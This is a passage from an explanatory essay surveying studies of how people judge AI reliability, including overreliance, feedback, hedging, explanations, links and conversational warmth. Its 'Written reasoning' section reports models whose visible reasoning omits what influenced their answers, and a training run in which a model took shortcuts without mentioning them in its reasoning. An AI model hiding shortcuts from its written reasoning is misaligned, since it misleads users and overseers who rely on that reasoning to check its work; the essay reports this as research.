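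Later results differ on whether models are better at producing things than at recognising or judging them. *GuessBench* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash produced acceptable pictures of objects built in the game Minecraft 80% of the time, but identified only 40% of the objects that players had built. Players' creations can be ambiguous, so the second task may have been harder. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), a stronger model agreed with 88% to 96% of eight models' judgements about answers, while the models themselves answered 16% to 99% of the questions correctly. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% correctly, but the stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its judgements. A model that answered 99% correctly must have been slightly better at answering than at judging, because agreement never exceeded 96%.

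Neither of these results compares models with people on both tasks, so they don't settle whether the original paradox persists. They do show that how well a model generates compared with how well it judges depends heavily on the model and the task. A user can't assume that a model that writes good summaries will be good at spotting a bad one, or the reverse.

The paradox is consistent with the theorem described earlier, which implies that generating valid text is harder than classifying it. The theorem compares two error rates of one model, while the paradox compares models with people. A model could be better than people at writing and worse at choosing, and still make fewer errors when choosing than when writing.

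The tests differ too. The theorem's classifier uses the model's own probabilities and is tested on every possible error, whereas GPT-4's 19% came from a test with deliberately difficult wrong answers, which was scored on its written choices. *The Future of Facts* (2026) supports the theorem's side with a comparison to human memory. Picking a name from a list is usually easier than recalling it, but can be hard when the names are very similar.

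### Why fluent language suggests understanding

The argument from type would apply equally to classifiers. Developers train a skin-lesion network only to match labels, so it presumably doesn't understand cancer. Few people make this argument, because few would assume that it does. Mancoridis and colleagues observe that when a classifier does well on X-rays, researchers conclude only that it works on X-rays like those in the test, not that it understands vision.

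People are more willing to attribute understanding to a system that uses language. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) trace this partly to Descartes's rule that the ability to use words appropriately in endlessly varied situations is the only reliable outward sign of thought. For centuries the rule rarely misled anyone, because only people had this ability. Freire and colleagues call seeing a mind behind text that merely resembles human communication "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. People attributed understanding even to ELIZA, an early chatbot that worked with superficial cues.

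Bender and colleagues add that a reader interprets any text by building a picture of who wrote it and what that person meant. The reader does the same with generated text, and the picture can feel like evidence about the system even though it comes from the reader's own skill with language.

Journalists' descriptions of AI may play a smaller part. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Most of them read articles describing either language models or recommendation systems in human-like or neutral terms. The wording had little or no immediate effect on their views on matters such as who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace workers. A text that warned of AI's dangers did shift opinions, so the experiment could detect a change. Participants weren't asked whether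 the systems understand anything, and repeated exposure might have a larger effect.

### What type can predict

Knowing a system's type helps a user guess where it will go wrong. A classifier has to choose from its list of labels even when none of them fits, and it may have learned to rely on a feature that only happened to accompany the right label in its training data. A language model is more likely to err when the right answer is unusual, and its error will tend to resemble the usual answer.

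*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test in which researchers altered technical definitions and asked models to spot the problem. One definition described spare components that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the researchers deleted the quoted phrase. A reasoning version of GPT-5.2 put the missing idea back when it paraphrased the definition, then marked the incomplete text as correct. Models without reasoning read the text more literally and flagged the omission. All the models missed 69 of the altered definitions.

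Someone who asks a language model to check a contract should worry most about a clause that looks standard but lacks a few words, because the model may fill the gap with what such clauses normally contain. Knowing that the system is a language model is a reason to read that clause personally, but finding out how often the model would miss such an omission requires testing it on contracts with known gaps.

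## How do people judge a model's reliability, and where do they go wrong?

Few people test a system on cases with known answers before relying on it. Most form an impression from the outputs they happen to see. In experiments, that impression depends heavily on which mistakes people can recognise and whether anyone tells them the right answer afterwards.

### Mistakes that people notice

In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2022), Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues showed 225 people sentences from shopping requests that made-up classifiers had labelled as describing either a laptop or a jacket. Each participant read 30 sentences labelled by one classifier, said whether they agreed with each label, and then estimated how many labels were right without being told the correct answers. Some sentences were easy because they mentioned a hood or pockets, but others, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap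 one", could describe either product.

Four of the classifiers labelled the same sentences, of which 10 were easy, 10 difficult and 10 impossible. One made no mistakes, and the other three made eight each, all at a single level of difficulty.

| Where the mistakes fell | Actual accuracy | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 100% | 82% |
| Impossible sentences | 73% | 78% |
| Difficult sentences | 73% | 73% |
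| Easy sentences | 73% | 66% |

Eight mistakes lowered the true accuracy by 27 percentage points. They lowered participants' estimate by 16 points when they were on easy sentences, but by only 4 points when they were on sentences where people could not recognise them. The 73% estimate in the third row matches the true accuracy only because participants missed some mistakes and also suspected some correct labels of being wrong, and these two errors cancelled out.

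People tended to agree with the label when they were in doubt. One classifier was right on only 2 of the 10 impossible sentences, yet participants agreed with it 67% of the time. A system will therefore look better than it is to someone who can't recognise its mistakes. A patient and a dermatologist could watch the same lesion classifier and form quite different ideas of its accuracy.

The timing and severity of a mistake also affect what people think of a classifier. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people each looked at 14 images with a classifier's labels. Some imagined they were military operators looking for security risks, and others imagined they were protecting children from harmful images on social media. Most saw one mild or severe false alarm, at the start, at the end or at a random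 point, and the rest saw none. Everyone then rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild mistake came last. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." It is reasonable to care about severity, since a mistake with serious consequences is a better reason for caution than one with minor ones. It is harder to justify trusting a classifier less because of when its mistake came, since one mistake in 14 implies the same accuracy wherever it falls, unless the classifier is getting worse.

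The evidence on timing is also fairly weak. Severe late mistakes significantly reduced trust only in the military setting, but setting had no significant effect in the overall analysis, and each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people. When Freel and colleagues excluded people who had seen no mistakes, the combined effect of severity and timing was no longer statistically significant. Their study measured trust, which is only loosely related to what people do.

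### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Older research on simpler tools produced two findings that seem to conflict. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion, the tendency to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it does better than human forecasters. People also judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human adviser's. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore described algorithm appreciation, a preference for an algorithm's judgement over a person's.

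Both can be true of the same person, because aversion is a reaction to seeing mistakes. Someone might prefer an algorithm at first and abandon it after an error. Anthis and colleagues list other things that affect reliance, such as whether people regard the task as objective, whether they can override the result, and whether someone has described the algorithm as a novice or an expert.

Neither tendency is necessarily a mistake. It is sensible to prefer an algorithm that is more accurate than the alternative, and to drop one after an error shows that it is less accurate. The label "aversion" fits best when people switch to a human judge who makes more errors than the algorithm did.

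### Guessing from one task to another

People use a language model for many different tasks, so they often have to guess how well it will do on one task from how it did on another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples of such guesses for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks that developers use to test language models.

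For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, which makes sense because a right answer about physics is little evidence of a model's knowledge of Japanese literature. To find more informative pairs, the researchers trained a text classifier during the survey to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Its predictions improved as the survey went on, so people must generalise in fairly regular ways. Their generalisations can still be wrong, because language models don't have the same pattern of strengths as people.

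Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to explain how a more capable model can give worse results. Suppose that Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user tries Model A, sees its limits, and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, which it answers correctly. The user then sees Model B solve a multivariable calculus problem, assumes that it can do all mathematics, and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. Model B gets 200 right and 100 wrong. It can answer everything that Model A can, but its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with Model A's 100%.

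Whether the user is worse off with Model B depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, both models have a net score of 100. If it does three times as much harm, Model A still scores 100, but Model B scores −100.

For their main result, the researchers used a model of how people generalise to work out which questions people would give to each language model. Larger models did better when mistakes mattered little, but when mistakes were serious, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose for them, because a short interaction had made people overconfident. These are old models, and nobody in the survey handed over any work. Regular users also see far more than one answer. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the model's age, because people have more reason to try a more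 impressive model on tasks where nobody has tested it.

Anthis and colleagues measured reliance by having 577 participants bid money to use an AI tool. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid to use it on new diagrams. They would write the prompts themselves and earn $0.50 for each success. For each task, the software drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth, so a bid of $0.25 implies a belief that the tool will succeed half of the time.

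| Failures in ten | Average bid | Chance of success the bid implies | Bid that the tool's record would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | 54% | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% | $0.25 |

People bid only slightly less after seeing more failures. The tool's success rate fell by 40 points from the first row to the last, but the success rate implied by their bids fell by only 12.

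The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because failures on easy diagrams are more surprising. But the average bids were $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. This seems to contradict the laptop and jacket experiment, where mistakes on easy sentences did the most damage. The results probably differ because people in that experiment had to spot the mistakes themselves, whereas here the researchers showed them the tool's failure rate. Difficulty may matter mainly because mistakes on hard tasks are harder to notice. However, the two experiments also differed in task and measure. And in a survey after the bidding, people's general expectations of AI had dropped slightly more if they had seen failures on easy diagrams.

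Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind a tool whose strengths and weaknesses differ from a human's, as long as they can predict them. For example, people readily rely on calculators, which can't hold a conversation but are far better than any person at arithmetic. A language model's strengths and weaknesses are much harder to predict than a calculator's.

### The effect of ground-truth feedback

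Ground-truth feedback means learning soon after a decision whether the output was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on its effect. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers secretly told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, both argued against whichever answer the participant had given.

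The third experiment gives the clearest comparison, because the researchers assigned its 420 students at random to get feedback or not. The fifth question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant therefore argued for a wrong answer, whatever its record. Among the students who had conversations, these shares ended up on the assistant's side:

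| | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| **With feedback** | 67% | 21% |
| **Without feedback** | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, the assistant's record made a large difference. Without feedback, the unhelpful assistant did slightly better than the helpful one, but the gap was not statistically significant.

Feedback led more students to follow a previously helpful assistant into an error, so the 67% is not a success for feedback. But the students' decision to defer to the assistant was reasonable, even though it happened to fail. By then they had seen the assistant get four out of four right, while two of their own four confident answers had turned out to be wrong.

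The results without feedback also need careful interpretation, because those students could not judge an assistant by how often it agreed with them. In the first four conversations, both assistants agreed with the student twice and disagreed twice. The helpful assistant agreed when the student was right, and the unhelpful one agreed when the student was wrong, so a student without feedback could tell them apart only by the quality of their arguments. Someone who knows a subject well can also learn from an assistant's disagreement. Most of their confident beliefs are true, so an assistant that keeps contradicting them is probably unreliable.

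Even so, the students failed to use some information they had. In the second experiment, where nobody got feedback, they sided with the helpful assistant in 83% of early disagreements and with the unhelpful one in only 53%, so they were noticing some bad arguments. But in the last conversation, on a question they had been unsure about, they followed the two assistants about equally often (90% and 89%). Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

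People's reliability ratings also didn't match their behavior. In the first experiment, which included feedback, participants rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them sided with it in the last conversation, which was again about a question they had been unsure of.

Trust in the assistants started high. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 won 83% of disagreements in the first conversation, while human advisers won 50%. GPT-5 won 90% of the final disagreements when its record was perfect and 55% when it had been right twice and wrong twice. The human advisers won about half in both cases. People seem to trust a language model from the start and trust it less when they learn of its mistakes, so a user who never learns of any has little reason to become more careful.

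Self-rated expertise in a subject did not make people harder to mislead. Those who said that they enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant.

Feedback is seldom as good in real life as it was in these experiments. A person who takes advice about a career or a diet may wait years for the result, and many other things could have caused it. The assistants were also much easier to tell apart than real ones, since one was always right and the other always wrong. An assistant that is right 90% of the time has a 66% chance of getting its first four answers right, and one that is right 70% of the time has a 24% chance. Four right answers are therefore only modest evidence that an assistant is reliable. The researchers also did not pay anyone for accuracy, so people with more at stake might have been more careful.

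### When an answer is always available

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still say they don't know something when an AI offers an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and were free to decline to answer. Some could ask a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had chosen questions that it nearly always got wrong.

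In the third experiment, with 843 people, half of the participants had money at stake. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The answers divided up as follows:

| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI, no money at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
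| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Participants with access to the AI almost never answered "I don't know". They also gave fewer right answers. Across the conditions without money at stake, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some participants must have given up an answer that they knew or could have guessed.

In the second experiment, participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Average confidence rose from 30 without the AI to 76 with it, and from 38 to 74 when money was at stake. The fourth experiment showed the AI's answer automatically, as many search engines now do. The share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask the AI.

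In the third experiment, having money at stake helped people a little. They asked the AI about 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake, and got more answers right. But under the payment rule, an answer was worth giving only if it was more than 50% likely to be right, and the answers people gave with AI were right far less often than that. By the figures in the table, people with AI lost about 36 cents each on average, while people without it lost about 3 cents.

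### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish this from deliberately handing over a task, as when using a calculator. Their three experiments gave 1,372 people short puzzles in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

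Participants with access to a chatbot could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a laboratory:

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available, its answer right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available, its answer wrong | 31.5% |

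People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident than those without it (77% compared with 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

These results show that the chatbot influenced people, but they are weaker evidence of surrender. Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and adopted a wrong answer from it. Across the three experiments, this happened in 73% of consultations that produced a wrong answer. That count would include someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, or someone who had already thought of the same wrong answer. The latter must have been common, since people without a chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to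 31.5% is a better measure of the harm the wrong answers did.

In the third experiment, some participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% among the other participants, and followed slightly more of its right answers (92% compared with 88%). This means they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, whereas most ways of making people more suspicious would lead them to follow fewer of both. The experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues offered payment without feedback and found only modest gains, while Jones and colleagues gave feedback without payment and found large effects. Feedback therefore probably explains much of the improvement, though the studies used quite different tasks.

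### Do experiments with wrong advice exaggerate the problem?

Most of what a good chatbot says is true, so a person who usually follows it will usually be right. An experiment that supplies mostly wrong advice removes this benefit and leaves only the errors that come from following the advice. Marcoccia and colleagues accept that following AI is usually rational, but argue that their own results can't reflect sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong.

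That argument fails because the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong, and they got no feedback. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on other questions has a good reason to accept an answer about a film they barely remember. Even the average confidence of 76 out of 100 would be about right for an assistant that answers three quarters of such questions correctly. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others. Participants who trusted one of these models as much would therefore have accepted far fewer wrong answers.

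Shaw and Nave, who write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", provide data that can put a number on the objection. If a share *a* of the chatbot's answers is right, the expected share of puzzles solved is

71.0% × *a* + 31.5% × (1 − *a*),

assuming that people use the chatbot as they did in the experiment. People without a chatbot solved 45.8%.

| Share of the chatbot's answers that are right | Puzzles solved with access |
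|---|---|
| 25% | 41% |
| 36% | 46% |
| 50% | 51% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 95% | 69% |

Access to the chatbot helps whenever it is right more than about 36% of the time. In the experiment, it was wrong about half the time, and people with access still did better overall than people without it.

The objection is a weaker explanation of why money changed people's behaviour. The advice about films was the same whether or not money was at stake, but people who could lose money asked for it less and got more answers right. Some of the others must have followed the AI because checking their own memory wasn't worth the effort, not because they had weighed up its reliability. That may be sensible in a film quiz, but it would be a bad habit to bring to a medical question.

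A good average is also little help on questions that a system nearly always gets wrong, such as those about obscure visual details, and users often can't tell when they have reached one. People followed the puzzle chatbot's right answers only 13 points more often than its wrong ones, so they weren't catching many errors. Experiments with wrong advice are a good way to measure how often people catch errors, but estimating the harm in practice also requires knowing how often the system is wrong on the questions people really ask.

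### Evidence of underreliance

The same puzzle data contain a good deal of underreliance. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time and people accepted and rejected its answers at the rates in the first experiment, then over 100 puzzles they would accept about 4 of its 5 wrong answers and reject about 7 of its 95 right ones. At these rates, rejected right answers outnumber accepted wrong ones once the chatbot's accuracy exceeds about 92%. People might well reject fewer right answers if they knew the chatbot was that accurate. An experiment that supplies only wrong advice can't detect underreliance.

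People can lose even more by not consulting a model at all. On the puzzles where the chatbot would have given the right answer, people with access to it still failed 29% of the time, mostly because they hadn't consulted it. This isn't underreliance by the strict definition, since they never saw an output to reject. Many may have wanted to solve the puzzles themselves. Some reluctance was also justified because the chatbot was wrong half of the time, but the same reluctance to use a reliable chatbot would waste much of its value.

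The bids for the diagram tool also suggest underreliance. After watching it succeed nine times out of ten, people bid $0.27 for a chance worth $0.45 based on its record. But they had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their skill, and cautious people bid less for any gamble. The classifier of shopping requests gives clearer evidence. It made no mistakes, but participants thought it was right only 82% of the time, or 95% when all the sentences were easy. The experiment's attention checks, which told people to answer "no", may have added a little to their doubt.

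The strongest evidence comes from a part of the third experiment by Jones and colleagues in which students saw only a one-line hint from an AI assistant, which named an answer without giving reasons. In one group the hints were always right, and feedback confirmed this after every question. Students in this group who had confidently chosen a wrong answer switched to the hint's answer 32% of the time on the first question and 28% on the fourth, after seeing three right hints in a row. Students who could talk to an equally accurate assistant switched to the right answer in 74% of disagreements on the first question and 90% on the fourth.

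## Which features of an answer help users tell right from wrong?

People who never learn whether an answer was right have to judge it by what they can see, such as its length, its tone, and any reasons or links that come with it. Each of these features can change how often people accept an answer. But a feature helps them tell right from wrong only if it affects their acceptance of right and wrong answers differently.

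Suppose people accept 70% of a chatbot's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If a friendlier tone raises those shares to 80% and 70%, people rely on the chatbot more, but the gap is still 10 points, so they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If links instead change the shares to 75% and 50%, the gap grows to 25 points, and people have become better at telling them apart.

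### Length and confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well readers can judge an answer from its text. In the first experiment, 122 people read language models' answers, each with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. To measure how well participants told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers calculated an AUC from these estimates. They calculated another AUC from the models' confidence, taken from token probabilities and not shown to participants.

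| Model and type of question | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal numbers held a good deal of information about which answers were doubtful, but the text conveyed very little of it to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, people who thought they knew the subject were not clearly better at judging the answers than people who didn't.

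In the second experiment, 179 other people saw answers with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words), a short one (24 to 34 words) or none. Longer explanations made them more confident that the answer was right. But the AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, so the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The same answers began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". People's confidence closely followed this wording, although the researchers had varied it without regard to whether the answer was right. The researchers then simulated a better system by keeping only the estimates for which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. Calibration and discrimination were both better among these estimates for all three models. This makes sense because the model's confidence partly distinguishes its right answers from its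 wrong ones, and well-matched wording passes that information on to readers who take it at face value. However, nobody in the experiment used a system whose wording always matched, and people might respond differently to one.

Better judgement also didn't lead to better decisions. Participants gave their own final answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched. Doubting an answer helps only if the user knows or can find a better one. When participants departed from the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

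A model's wording can't separate right answers from wrong ones better than its underlying confidence does. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the usual AUC of that confidence between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. Even when "I am not sure" accurately reflects the model's confidence, it is therefore a better reason to check the answer than to reject it.

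Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models sound surer than their own numbers justify. The people who rate answers during training may prefer detailed, assured ones. Also, once a model has written an answer, it tends to continue with text that fits that answer, much as people talk up a choice they have already made.

### Hedging

Developers can't match wording to confidence perfectly, so some right answers will be hedged. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) placed hedges at random to isolate their effect. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. In two of the groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the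 other ("It's not clear, but...").

| | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did not see the AI's answers | 78% | 35% |
| Saw them without hedges | 89% | 67% |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92% | 56% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 95% | 67% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 52% |

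First-person hedges lowered agreement with wrong answers by 8 points and with right ones by only 3, although the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to check other sources. People who saw first-person hedges reported searching the web themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Impersonal hedges lowered agreement with wrong answers by 15 points and with right ones by 12, so they mostly reduced reliance on answers in general. These breakdowns come from an exploratory analysis, so the exact differences are uncertain.

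Overall, people who saw first-person hedges in the AI's answers got 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for those who saw the answers without hedges. People without the AI did best, at 74%. They searched the web for 93% of the questions, while people who saw the unhedged answers did so for 19%. If the AI had been right more than half of the time, the group without it would probably not have done best. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

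The effect of a hedge depends on how confident the system usually sounds. In *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), people played a trivia game in which they saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on a moderately confident phrase less often when the system usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. They were also more willing to rely on the AI for calculations than for other subjects when its wording was equally confident. Because the game hid the answers, it measured how willing people were to rely on the AI, not how well they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

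### Explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations help readers catch mistakes. In the study, 308 people were given difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an AI's answer, which was right half the time. The answers included an explanation, three links to web pages, both, or neither.

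| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

In the first row, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible.

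Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The participants' ratings are the clearest sign that explanations didn't help them tell the two apart. When asked how well the AI had justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave it 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. For wrong answers without links, the share who would have asked one fell from 65% without an explanation to 28% with one.

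A feature that mainly makes people rely more on the AI can still improve results if the AI is accurate enough. Based on the figures in the table, explanations alone would lead to more right final answers than links alone if the AI were right on more than about 75% of the questions. At 90%, people would get about 72% right with explanations and 69% with links. They would do better with explanations because they would accept more of the AI's right answers, though they would also accept more of its wrong ones. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate AI.

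### Contradictions

Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. The AI answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. In another case it said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83% of those with consistent explanations.

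A contradiction was a reliable warning in this experiment, since it appeared in 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers and in none of the 12 for right ones. Most people missed it or accepted the answer anyway. The absence of a contradiction was much less informative. At these rates, if half of all answers are wrong and readers reject every answer whose explanation contains a contradiction, about 43% of the remaining answers are still wrong.

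The researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the difference. They also generated the wrong explanations by asking a model to justify a wrong answer, and explanations a model writes for its own mistakes may contradict themselves more or less often.

### Links and claims of authority

Links were the only feature in the experiment that both raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones. Without an explanation, the increase was 6 points and the decrease was 10.

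Most of the benefit of links went to people who opened them. They agreed with 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, while people who had links but didn't open them agreed with 75% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones. This may be partly because more careful people are more likely to click. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, and some wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer seem more credible.

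The links in this experiment led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages. Users can't count on that, since 31% of the answers in the EBU and BBC news study described earlier had significant sourcing problems. A link helps a user tell right from wrong only if the page exists and deals with the claim. If the user doesn't open it, a link can make a wrong answer seem more credible.

Phrases such as "research shows" or "according to experts" are much weaker evidence than links, because they give the reader no source to open, and they are far more common. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 368,644 chatbot answers from real conversations between 2023 and 2025. Their software detected appeals to outside authority in 31.9% of the answers but a written web address in only 1.33%. A small manual check suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were false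 alarms, which would still leave about 16 answers with an appeal for every one with a web address. The two were almost uncorrelated, so an answer that appeals to authority is hardly more likely than another to include a web address. Some of the published records may have lost links that users originally saw.

### Written reasoning

Some products show the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this text may not describe how the model reached the answer. Developers often reward a model for getting the final answer right. Written steps can help with that because the model builds on the text it has already written, but they can help without mentioning everything that influenced the answer.

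Chen, Benton and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor thought the answer was A. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had presumably influenced it. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of a fuller account.

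Training can make written reasoning even less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The drop in openly discussed shortcuts did not mean that the model took fewer, so someone who read only the reasoning could have been misled. Google cites the run to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

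A mistake in a model's visible reasoning is a reason to doubt its conclusion. But even when the reasoning has no visible mistakes, the conclusion may have been influenced by something the model didn't mention, such as an opinion that the user included in the question.

### Warmth and conversational style

Friendliness has no obvious connection with accuracy, but it can make people rely more on an answer. In the trivia game, Zhou and colleagues added greetings such as "I'm happy to help!" to some of the AI's replies. The greetings made the AI seem much warmer and somewhat more competent, and reliance rose slightly, by 1.7% on average. The people whose opinion of the AI's competence rose most also increased their reliance most.

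*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a similar effect on credibility. Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try a health chatbot that always gave false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. People found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether a chatty style would also have helped people accept true answers.

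In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants each answered six factual questions with either a warm or a neutral chatbot, which was right on three and wrong on three. Participants could consult any other source. When the chatbot was wrong, they agreed with it more often if it was warm. The researchers suggest that warmth works indirectly, perhaps by making people less sure of their own view. A user should therefore not count a warm tone in an answer's favour, though it isn't evidence that the answer is wrong.

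### Warnings, highlights and hidden answers

Designers can also add features that the model's answer doesn't contain. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three of them with 400 participants, who answered two law-school reasoning questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers varied whether the advice was good or bad. They tested:

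- **A disclaimer** after every piece of advice, which began "Remember to verify this information".
- **Highlighting** of words that the model had found improbable. Tokens with a probability below about 37% appeared in red, and those between 37% and 61% in pink.
- **A hidden answer**, where the advice argued for an option without naming it, or gave the steps of a calculation without the result.

The results for the reasoning questions use two measures. RAIR is how often people switch to the advice when it is right, and RSR is how often they keep their own answer when the advice is wrong. RSR here also includes cases where both the person and the advice were wrong. If people switched at random, RAIR and RSR would add up to about 100%.

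| | RAIR | RSR | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 44% | 110% |
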